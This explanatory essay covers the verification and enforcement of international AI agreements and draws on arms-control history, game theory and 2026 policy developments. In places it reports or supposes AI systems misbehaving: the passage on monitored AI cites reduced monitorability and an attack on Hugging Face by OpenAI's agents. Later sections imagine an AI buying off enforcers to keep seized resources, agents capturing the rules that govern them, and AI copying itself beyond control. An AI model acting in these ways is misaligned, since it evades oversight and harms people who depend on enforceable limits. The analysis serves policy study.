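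The IAEA needs time to evaluate even the states that adopt the Additional Protocol. At the end of 2021, 132 states had the protocol in force, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project. The IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in 72 of them remained in peaceful use. It was still evaluating the other 60, which is not evidence that they were cheating. Evaluation takes time because it is much harder to confirm that a whole country contains no secret reactor than that a reactor contains the declared amount of fuel.

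### Proposals for AI agreements

Baker and colleagues began with an IAEA framework when they considered how states could verify an agreement on AI. They concentrate on projects that use thousands of specialised AI chips for several months. The inspected state would declare the chips it owns and how it uses them, and the inspectors would then have to establish that:

- the state used its chips as it said,
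- the AI models, data and code it declared follow the rules,
- it did not make other large uses of the declared chips, and
- it has no large hidden collection of chips.

The proposal has six "layers" of verification. Each layer, if complete, would cover all four tasks, and using several would provide backups if one failed.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips produce signed records of their work | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features |
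| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare physical readings with declared work | A small violation may fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | The accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie convincingly |
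| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence of their own | Other countries may be unable to check it |

Inspectors can look for secret work at a known site by accounting for the time its chips spend running. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can match 7 million of these to permitted work, only 200,000 are unaccounted for, equivalent to about 280 chips running continuously. Inspectors could also rerun random parts of a declared training run to see whether they get similar results. A clever cheat might fabricate a run that passes this test, so inspectors would need further tests.

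*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a way to limit what chips can do without inspecting their code. Inspectors could put chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but very slow connections outside it. The chips could still answer users' questions efficiently, but many groups could not easily work together to train a large model. Inspectors would need physical access to make sure nobody added faster connections.

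Scher and Thiergart would rather locate chips by tracking them from the factory than by searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips and the equipment to produce them, and developers are learning to spread training across several sites. Inspectors could count chips and install security cameras immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart think such access can often make up for immature technology, but that most of the mechanisms they review need years of research.

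Baker and colleagues similarly expect states to be able to get round the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress, though they outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identify. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security device that had a high security certification. If existing AI chips turned out to be insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

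The monitoring layers that rely on people could be ready sooner, and a defector did much to expose Biopreparat. But it is hard to predict how well these layers would work against a small and loyal group.

### Hidden data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Koopmanschap and Barten examined which part of an AI agreement would become unenforceable first as dangerous AI systems came to need less computing power. They think inspectors could keep control of known chips and track new ones through the few companies that make them. Finding existing chips in undeclared places is harder.

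They estimate how well each detection method works on data centres of different sizes, measured by computing power in Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre equivalent to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. It would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but would need cooling equipment that is unusual on a building that small. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A data centre with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

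Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four of the smaller ones. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because factories and cryptocurrency miners also use large amounts of power continuously.

Koopmanschap and Barten also consider who owns the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden data centre.

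Data centres that nobody tries to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively concealed them, although a site at the upper end of this range would be difficult to hide.

Such sites may not exist, and the 10,000 figure is uncertain because it rests on a single study using public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not investigate active concealment enough. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which might be another way to break an agreement.

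Whether a hidden site of this size would matter depends on the limit it was meant to evade. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | About 3 days | About 8 years |
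| 100,000 H100s | About 7 hours | About 10 months |

A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could break the strictest limit in less than a week but would be nearly useless for breaking the loosest. The stricter limits may become more necessary as developers find ways to train dangerous systems with less computing power. Tracking new chips would at least prevent a state from adding to its hidden stock.

### What inspection gives away

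Inspectors could find more violations if they could enter any building and read any file, but few governments would allow this. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to assure other states that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens that state's security. They think this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Their cases include Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War and the military rivalry between the superpowers during the Cold War.

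Suppose an agreement is worth 8 to a state, and the other side will sign only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting cheating. Light inspections would detect 30 per cent of violations and reveal secrets worth 2. Full inspections would detect 80 per cent but reveal secrets worth 12. The other side would reject light inspections and the state would reject full ones, so they would fail to agree even if both meant to comply. A new method that detected 65 per cent of violations and revealed secrets worth 3 would make an agreement possible.

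Much of the work on verifying AI agreements aims to find such a method. An AI developer's most valuable secrets include its algorithms and its models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Baker and colleagues suggest running inspectors' tests on secure computers that release only a little information, such as whether a model passed. The inspected state would control what left the building, and the inspectors would secure the computers so the state could not tamper with the tests. Both sides would have to trust the equipment, so each would want to examine its design and check that nobody had altered it.

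Information about where chips are is less sensitive than information about what they do. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker choose targets. But a list of declared data centres doesn't rule out an undeclared one. Ruling that out might require inspectors to enter military bases and other secret buildings that have nothing to do with AI.

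Honest states have secrets too, so a state acting in bad faith can use secrecy as an excuse to keep inspectors out. An agreement could treat every refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but honest states would then have to reveal their secrets or be treated as cheats. Baker and colleagues also describe milder responses to ambiguous evidence, such as asking for an explanation or conducting a more focused investigation. These would do less harm to honest states but give a cheat more time to move its equipment.

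### When the monitored party is an AI system

The party that needs monitoring can be an AI system. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports reduced monitorability.

Inspectors may also have much less time to detect a violation by software than one that involves building a weapon or a data centre. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). These dates are evidence of slow detection, not of bad faith. A one-week delay might be acceptable for a violation that took months, but OpenAI learned of its agents' role too late to stop a three-day attack.

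## How enforcement fails after a violation is found

In January 1961, while governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé published the article "After Detection—What?". Most of the debate was about whether instruments could detect a secret test. Iklé pointed out that a government planning one would also consider how other countries would respond if they detected it, and would go ahead if it believed it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

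### What the violator expects

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines four possible reactions to a violation: an outcry from world opinion, a political response by the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further than that.

Roberts explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001) that Iklé expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. Iklé thought economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. They would also be hard to keep up, because the injured government might have other plans that seemed more important than punishing a past violation.

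Restoring the old balance is also a weak deterrent, because a violator that is caught only breaks even. Suppose a secret test programme is worth 10 to the violator if it goes undetected, and the other parties will do no more than cancel out that advantage if they detect it. Even with a 90 per cent chance of detection, cheating gains the violator 1 on average. Iklé summed up the violator's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the other parties would instead leave it 5 worse off than before it cheated, it would lose 3.5 on average.

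Iklé therefore wanted the injured countries to go beyond restoration by treating the violation as evidence of aggressive intentions, giving up on negotiated restraint and rearming. But this would hurt them too, since they would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. The violator can foresee this as easily as they can, and may conclude that they won't go through with it.

### From discovery to penalty

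In the compliance condition, *S* is what a party loses once the others have caught it. Before the party loses anything, the others must identify who was responsible, agree that it broke a rule, be willing to act, have the means to act, and act in time. A strong party can escape the loss by preventing any one of these.

A powerful adversary can hide its responsibility for a violation by working through others. Governments use front companies and hackers with no official connection to them. AI agents may be able to do something similar, because several websites already let them hire people to do things in the physical world, as Kolt notes. Investigators who caught one of these people might learn very little about who gave the instructions.

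Proving a violation to other governments can be harder than discovering it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, and Roberts thinks some of them stopped trusting American evidence as a result. He adds that governments may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing the violator. A violator can exploit this by offering a half-plausible excuse.

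Governments that accept the evidence may still not care enough to act. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, who had Iraq nearby to worry about, showed little interest in North Korea's violations, while East Asian members, who had North Korea nearby, showed little interest in Iraq's.

A party can prevent the others from punishing it by becoming stronger or by making them depend on it. If a country's hospitals and banks all ran on one AI system, switching the system off would also harm the country. A party that needs only a few more weeks to finish a weapon can delay enforcement by agreeing to talks and asking for more evidence until the weapon is ready.

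Suppose each of the five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All five then succeed only 33 per cent of the time, so the expected value of a penalty of 40 is about 13, even if detection is certain. That still deters a party that would gain 10 by cheating. But if the party can reduce the chance that other parties are willing to act from 80 per cent to 10 per cent, the chance that all five steps succeed falls to 4 per cent and the expected penalty to 1.6. The party would then cheat even if it were certain to be detected.

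### North Korea, 1985–2006

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but did not bring an inspection agreement with the IAEA into force until April 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, but inspectors' samples suggested it had separated more. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites that it suspected held nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations and reported it to the United Nations Security Council.

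After the inspectors had done their job, the Security Council passed a resolution on 11 May calling on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, but imposed no penalty. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. After another crisis, it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States in October 1994, freezing its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. According to Roberts, the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions played an important part in North Korea's decisions.

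The freeze lasted about eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which is another way to make material for a bomb, and the oil deliveries soon stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it again announced that it was leaving the treaty, and claimed the withdrawal would take effect the next day because it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February, but the Council took no action. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later, thirteen and a half years after the IAEA's first finding.

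North Korea was poor and much weaker than the countries trying to stop it. But its artillery could hit Seoul, so a military strike might have led to a great many deaths in South Korea. China, which had a veto in the Security Council, did not want its neighbour to collapse. North Korea also traded so little that sanctions could take less from it than from most countries. A party can therefore avoid punishment even if it isn't the strongest, as long as punishing it would harm the others more than they are willing to accept.

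The treaty also allowed North Korea to withdraw, since any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A country can use its years of membership to learn nuclear technology and then leave before it tests a bomb. Enforcement did delay this through the Agreed Framework, but only for as long as both sides preferred the bargain to the alternatives.

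### Why the enforcers must act together

North Korea's opponents could easily have overpowered it if they had all been willing to accept the consequences. The political scientist Barry Weingast explained in 1997 why people in this position often fail to act. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens to stay in power. If he violates the rights of both, both have a reason to resist, so he does better to violate the rights of one and share the proceeds with the other.

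Suppose the ruler takes 4 from group B. Resistance works only if groups A and B both take part, and each loses 1 by resisting. The ruler has taken nothing from A, so if A thinks only about today it will stay out, and B will give in because it can't win alone. To make sure A stays out, the ruler can give it 1 of the 4 and keep 3. A would then lose 2 by resisting, because it would also lose the bribe.

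Group A might resist anyway because it could be the next victim. If B would refuse to help a group that had abandoned it, A risks losing 4 later by standing aside now. A should help B if it thinks the chance of that loss is more than 25 per cent, or more than 50 per cent if the ruler has offered the bribe.

Both groups also have to recognise the same act as a violation, or one will resist while the other does nothing. Weingast thinks creating this agreement is one of the main purposes of a constitution. If it clearly forbids the ruler to dissolve parliament, for example, each group knows when to act and can expect the other to do the same. A careful ruler will therefore prefer violations that are open to argument, and victims whom other citizens dislike.

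An adversary that can produce things other people badly want could easily divide its opponents. Suppose ten countries have promised to cut off an AI system's electricity and chips if it seizes resources, and the cutoff works only if at least six take part. The seizure is worth 100 to the system. If five countries would each stand aside in return for something worth 4, such as a new drug or a better air defence, the system gives up 20 and keeps 80. The five may know this is a mistake in the long run, but each can tell itself that the other nine will deal with the problem.

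Weingast's ruler still needs one group's support. If he could do without both, it wouldn't matter how well they coordinated.

### When the adversary supplies the enforcers

Rulers normally depend on police, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. A party could remove this check by bribing or replacing the people who would enforce the rules against it. Kolt describes how AI agents might come to do much of these people's work without plotting to. In 2023 a city government in Brazil used AI to draft a law, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do the same nationally. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and help draft opinions. If this continues, AI agents may eventually decide which laws to enforce and against whom.

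An agent in such a position could change the rules that apply to it. Kolt imagines one that writes lenient cryptocurrency regulations, or enforces existing ones less strictly, so that it and other agents can trade more freely online. What it wanted to do would then be legal, so even perfect inspections would find no breach, and nobody would have grounds to respond.

AI systems already contribute to rules for AI systems. Anthropic guides its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, and credits several Claude models as authors alongside five employees. Kolt stresses that the company invited the models to take part and that they did not scheme to do so. The example shows that people may hand over a share in rule-making long before anyone tries to take it from them, though it is not evidence of capture.

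Dividing power between several institutions is the traditional protection against capture. Suppose a legislator, a judge and an investigator each have a one in ten chance of wrongly favouring an AI system that breaks the rules. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three favour it is one in a thousand. But Kolt expects the agents in different institutions to run on a few underlying models, because the leading models are noticeably better than the rest. Three agents built on the same model might share its biases, so the chance that all three fail together could be close to one in ten.

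AI could also make enforcement much stronger. An agent that never tired could detect tax evasion and fraud that human officials have no time to pursue, and respond immediately. Kolt worries that agents that noticed and punished every small infraction could also crush protest and civil disobedience. In Weingast's model, citizens restrain the ruler by threatening to resist together, but whoever controlled such agents could ignore that threat.

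Companies have long influenced their regulators, yet governments still punish some of these companies. Courts, journalists and competitors often have their own reasons to expose a captured agency. Misconduct by AI agents in government could also be exposed and punished, if the people who appoint the agents keep some of the institutions that are supposed to control them independent of them.

### Enforcement by sabotage

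If no central authority can enforce a rule, each party can try to enforce it alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a treaty to halt dangerous AI development would fail without a threat of force. It describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that bids aggressively for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

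Some argue that a rival's project to build a very powerful AI system threatens other states either way, because the rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate them. On this view, the other states will act before the project is finished, and a state that expects this will see little point in starting.

The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first gather information about the project. Hackers or bribed employees might then corrupt its data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, a state could openly attack data centres or their power stations, first over the internet and then with missiles. Finally, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

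This avoids some of the difficulties that North Korea exploited. A state that feels threatened does not need to persuade the Security Council or assemble a coalition, and it acts while it still can. But it must be able to spy on its rival's project and damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think both are fairly easy at present. They say a single undisclosed flaw in iPhones or the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Burying a data centre to protect it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still attack the site during construction.

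Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates several objections that he and two RAND colleagues raised earlier. He thinks the threat lacks credibility because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous. A state might also race to finish before its rivals attacked, then use its new AI system to stop them. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

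The comparison with nuclear deterrence also troubles him. In the Cold War each superpower could strike back after an attack, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. Under MAIM, both sides must always be ready to attack first.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later replied to critics, and the original strategy already addresses some of these points. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks could do enough damage. They want governments to agree in advance on what each stage of escalation means, and to build large data centres far from cities. States could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies or attack data centres that only ran consumer services. The inspectors might be AI systems that report only whether a project is following the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff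 as temporary.

These answers do more to reduce the risk of escalation than to help governments detect what their rivals are doing. Inspections would help, but hidden data centres would hinder them as they hinder other monitoring. Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough for a saboteur to pass off an attack as an ordinary failure. That would slow a project down without provoking a crisis, but a government that blames its own engineers does not learn that its rivals will punish it for trying again. A more obvious attack would give a clearer warning but would also be more likely to start a war.

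MAIM also works best against a party that needs large, fragile facilities. If developers learned to train powerful systems on scattered chips, or if an AI system had already copied itself elsewhere, there might be no single project left to sabotage.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he also recommends better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind and, above all, resilience. Governments would protect power grids and other infrastructure, prepare people for disruption, and disperse, hide and defend their own AI facilities. Each side would remain able to retaliate after an attack.

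Mazarr's plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance lets one country dominate the others. He thinks a long series of separate dangers is more likely, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen or AI models causing harm on their own. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was one such danger. If he is right, the injured parties will usually survive a violation and be able to respond.

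If the forecast is wrong, a state that shows restraint could still be waiting while a rival completes a decisive violation. Resilience would still be useful, because it makes a successful attack less likely and keeps alive the people who might punish a failed one. But dispersing and hiding AI facilities would also make an agreement harder to verify, since an inspector can't easily tell whether a data centre's owner hid it for safety or to cheat.

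### A treaty that permits force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence an extreme danger, has drafted a treaty backed by the threat of sabotage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban the largest training runs and place most advanced chips under monitoring. Members would normally respond to a violation with trade restrictions, frozen assets or an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed or there was no time to try them, members could sabotage the project, seize chips or destroy facilities by military force.

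They could do this to countries that had never signed, so a country could not protect itself by leaving the treaty, as North Korea did. Members would also have to keep the force proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the danger had passed. In return, the others would agree not to retaliate or treat it as a provocation.

A limit of 10²⁴ operations on a training run makes it clearer when to act than MAIM does. Governments can use numbers to argue about whether a run exceeded the limit, whereas calling something an "aggressive bid for dominance" is partly a judgement about motives. In Weingast's terms, the limit is a line on which the enforcers can coordinate.

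But the members would have to supply the force themselves. They could probably disable a data centre in a small country. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the others would face a nuclear power. It would have promised not to retaliate, but if it had signed in bad faith, it would not intend to keep that promise either.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

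- technical controls to keep models from hacking or from entering computer systems in unintended ways,
- an internal team to check that those controls work,
- an outside auditor, and
- an independent committee of the company's board, which reviews the audits and makes the company fix problems.

The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it to the board committee, but if the committee does nothing, the accord requires nobody outside the company to act. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable when the inspected company hires the inspectors.

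Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported at the time that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials on 4 October, which has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Officials met the companies again on 3 December, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but they do not create a penalty for missing them.

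Ordinary law may provide a means of enforcement even though the accord is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. A company that publicly claimed to have safety controls when it had none might therefore face legal action for misleading people.

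Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed in September to begin a dialogue on AI, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments promising a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

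Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report citing Reuters). He also told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed any global regulation of AI (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

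If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked an American company, Beijing could use an incident channel to explain quickly what had happened, and Washington would be less likely to retaliate against the wrong party. A government acting in bad faith could use the same channel to send a false explanation. The agreement on military operations has a different weakness, because a government that broke it could say that its operation was not a major one.

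A penalty already in place deters a country only if the other side would lift it in return for good behaviour. The United States could threaten to restrict chip sales if China broke an AI agreement, but it tightened those restrictions for other reasons on 16 November, a few days before the leaders met.

### Rules that hold without a central enforcer

States keep most of their international obligations even though no world government can compel them to, which suggests that central enforcement matters less than these failures imply. Roberts notes that the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures in the four decades after Iklé's article. He infers that violations, taken together, were not bad enough to deter presidents from making new agreements or the Senate from approving them.

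Some rules need almost no enforcement. For example, an airline that ignored foreign air traffic controllers would endanger its own passengers. In other cases, fear of exclusion or a sense of obligation may be enough to make parties comply.

The reply is convincing when the parties will keep dealing with one another, cheating brings a modest gain, and the others can recover from a breach and respond to it later. Most treaties on trade, travel and communications meet these conditions, as do some arms control agreements. An agreement between humans and AI systems could also meet them, as long as each still needed things from the other.

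The Chemical Weapons Convention relies partly on a need of this kind. Its members refuse to sell certain chemicals to countries that stay outside it. Industry uses the same chemicals for ordinary products, so countries that import them have a good reason to join. The restriction would have little effect on a country that makes all its own chemicals.

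## Agreements made before power shifts

An agreement that suits both sides now can fail because one of them will be much stronger later. The side that expects to grow stronger may sincerely intend to keep its word, but it can't bind itself now not to demand better terms later, and the other side knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

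War wastes resources, so two sides that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a division that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and may gain by misrepresenting them. Another is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, even if they hide nothing and understand each other's motives perfectly.

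James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger killed in the first betrayal can't retaliate.

A shift in power can cause the same difficulty. Suppose a declining country and a rising country have one unit of resources to divide in each of three periods. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 units and the winner takes everything from then on. The declining country has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period, but only a 10 per cent chance after that.

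Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4 to each country. Both would do better by sharing every unit equally, which would give them 1.5 each. But by the second period, war will be worth only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the declining country. The rising country can then offer it just 0.1 for the last two periods together, and it will have no better option. Even if the rising country gives up the whole first unit, peace is worth only 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to the declining country, so it attacks now.

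This calculation follows Fearon in assuming that the rising country sets the terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead calculates the most that a rising party could credibly concede. The rising country could get 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 by fighting in the second period, so it would never accept less. That leaves at most 0.3 for the declining country, so peace would be worth at most 1.3 to it, still less than 1.4.

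Under Powell's general condition, war follows if the rising party could get so much more by fighting next period than by fighting now that the difference exceeds the surplus from peace. That surplus is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting now. In the example, the rising country's expected payoff from war increases by 0.3, from 1.4 to 1.7, while the surplus is only 3 − 1.4 − 1.4 = 0.2. If fighting reduced the rising country's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, the surplus would be 0.4 and a peaceful deal would be possible.

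Fearon stresses that the declining country can want war because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not fear an attack. A pact that only forbade violence would therefore leave the motive for war in place.

In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia was becoming too strong. Russia might have liked to promise not to use its new strength to push into the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

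A commitment problem doesn't make war certain, so a large shift in power is better evidence that war is a danger than that it will happen. Fearon points out that German leaders seem at first to have hoped Russia would back down, so fear of Russian growth made them more willing to risk a war but did not cause it alone. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

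### Treaties and battles in North America

In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), Anderson and McChesney model disputes over land between Native Americans and settlers. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, they adapted economists' tools for explaining legal disputes. People who sue each other have reason to settle because trials are expensive, and both sides in a land dispute could similarly save by negotiating. The American Conservative explains that the choice between raiding and trading depends on their relative costs. Better weapons reduce the cost of raiding, while clear land rights that other tribes recognise reduce the cost of trading.

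From the founding of the United States to about 1830, treaties with Native American tribes were frequent and battles rare. According to a newspaper summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the army expanded during the Civil War, the number of battles soared and treaties ceased. In 1871 Congress voted to ratify no more of them.

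Anderson and McChesney attribute much of this change to the growth of a standing army. Settlers who wanted land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, but now they could leave the fighting to soldiers paid by taxpayers. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* quotes their point that professional soldiers form a class "whose personal welfare increases with warfare". The two summaries date the change differently, Reason's to the Mexican War of the 1840s and the Independent Institute's to 1865.

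Cheaper fighting also affects the terms of a peaceful deal. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to whoever holds it, settlers have an 80 per cent chance of taking it from a tribe by force, and a fight would cost each side 20. Fighting is then worth 60 to the settlers, so they would pay up to 40 for the land. If taxpayers cover 15 of the settlers' costs, fighting is worth 75 to them and they will pay at most 25. The two sides can still agree, but the tribe gets less, and there is less room for error if either side misjudges the other's strength.

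*The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested a similar idea on actual treaties and concluded that the American government used its superior military strength to pay less for land. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) also emphasises that relations could be coercive without open war. A count of treaties and battles therefore shows how often the two sides avoided fighting, but not how well the treaties protected the weaker side.

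Some historians doubt that the standing army made so much difference. History News Network's *When Numbers Make Bad History* points out that the early United States found armed men whenever it needed them, using Creek allies against the Seminoles, for example, and paying settler paramilitaries to raid villages. If so, taxpayers were already covering some of the settlers' costs long before the 1840s. *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010), on the same site, rejects the Independent Institute essay's claim that the change from militias to an army turned a peaceful frontier violent. The army also grew during a period of rapid settlement, so the figures alone can't show how much each contributed.

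### The Black Hills, 1868–1980

The Treaty of Fort Laramie ended a war that the United States had not won. The Lakota, a branch of the Sioux, and their allies had fought against forts along the Bozeman Trail, a route to the Montana goldfields. In 1868 the government agreed to abandon the forts. It also set aside a reservation that included all of present-day South Dakota west of the Missouri River for the Sioux's "absolute and undisturbed use". In return the Sioux agreed to stop fighting and gave up most of their claims to land elsewhere.

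As a safeguard against later pressure, the treaty barred the Sioux from giving up any land they held in common on the reservation unless three-quarters of their adult men signed.

Over the next few years the Sioux lost power relative to the United States. The bison herds were collapsing, and many Sioux came to depend on government food. In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer reported gold in the Black Hills, which were inside the reservation. The army at first tried to keep prospectors out, but in 1875 President Grant decided to stop enforcing the ban. The government tried to buy the hills and failed.

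War broke out in 1876. The Sioux and their allies defeated Custer in June, but in August Congress declared that it would provide no more food unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Government commissioners collected the signatures of only about 10 per cent of the adult men. Congress took the land anyway in February 1877, less than nine years after the treaty.

It was easy to verify that the government had not met the three-quarters rule, but the Sioux could no longer punish it for the violation. One of their leaders, Sitting Bull, fled to Canada and returned to surrender in 1881. EBSCO's *Native America-White Relations* dates the end of direct warfare to the Sioux surrender that followed the Wounded Knee Massacre of December 1890, in which soldiers killed about three hundred people.

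The Sioux needed permission from Congress to sue, and got it in 1920. A court dismissed their claim in 1942. Congress passed a law in 1978 that allowed the courts to reconsider it. In *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that the government had taken the Black Hills and owed compensation. The award was $17.1 million, the land's estimated value in 1877, plus simple interest of 5 per cent a year, which came to about $105 million.

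The judgment officially recognized that the government had taken the Sioux's land without paying a fair price, and it gave them a right to compensation. It did not return the land or restore their power to refuse a sale. The Sioux tribes have declined the money because they want the land back, and the fund has grown to more than a billion dollars.

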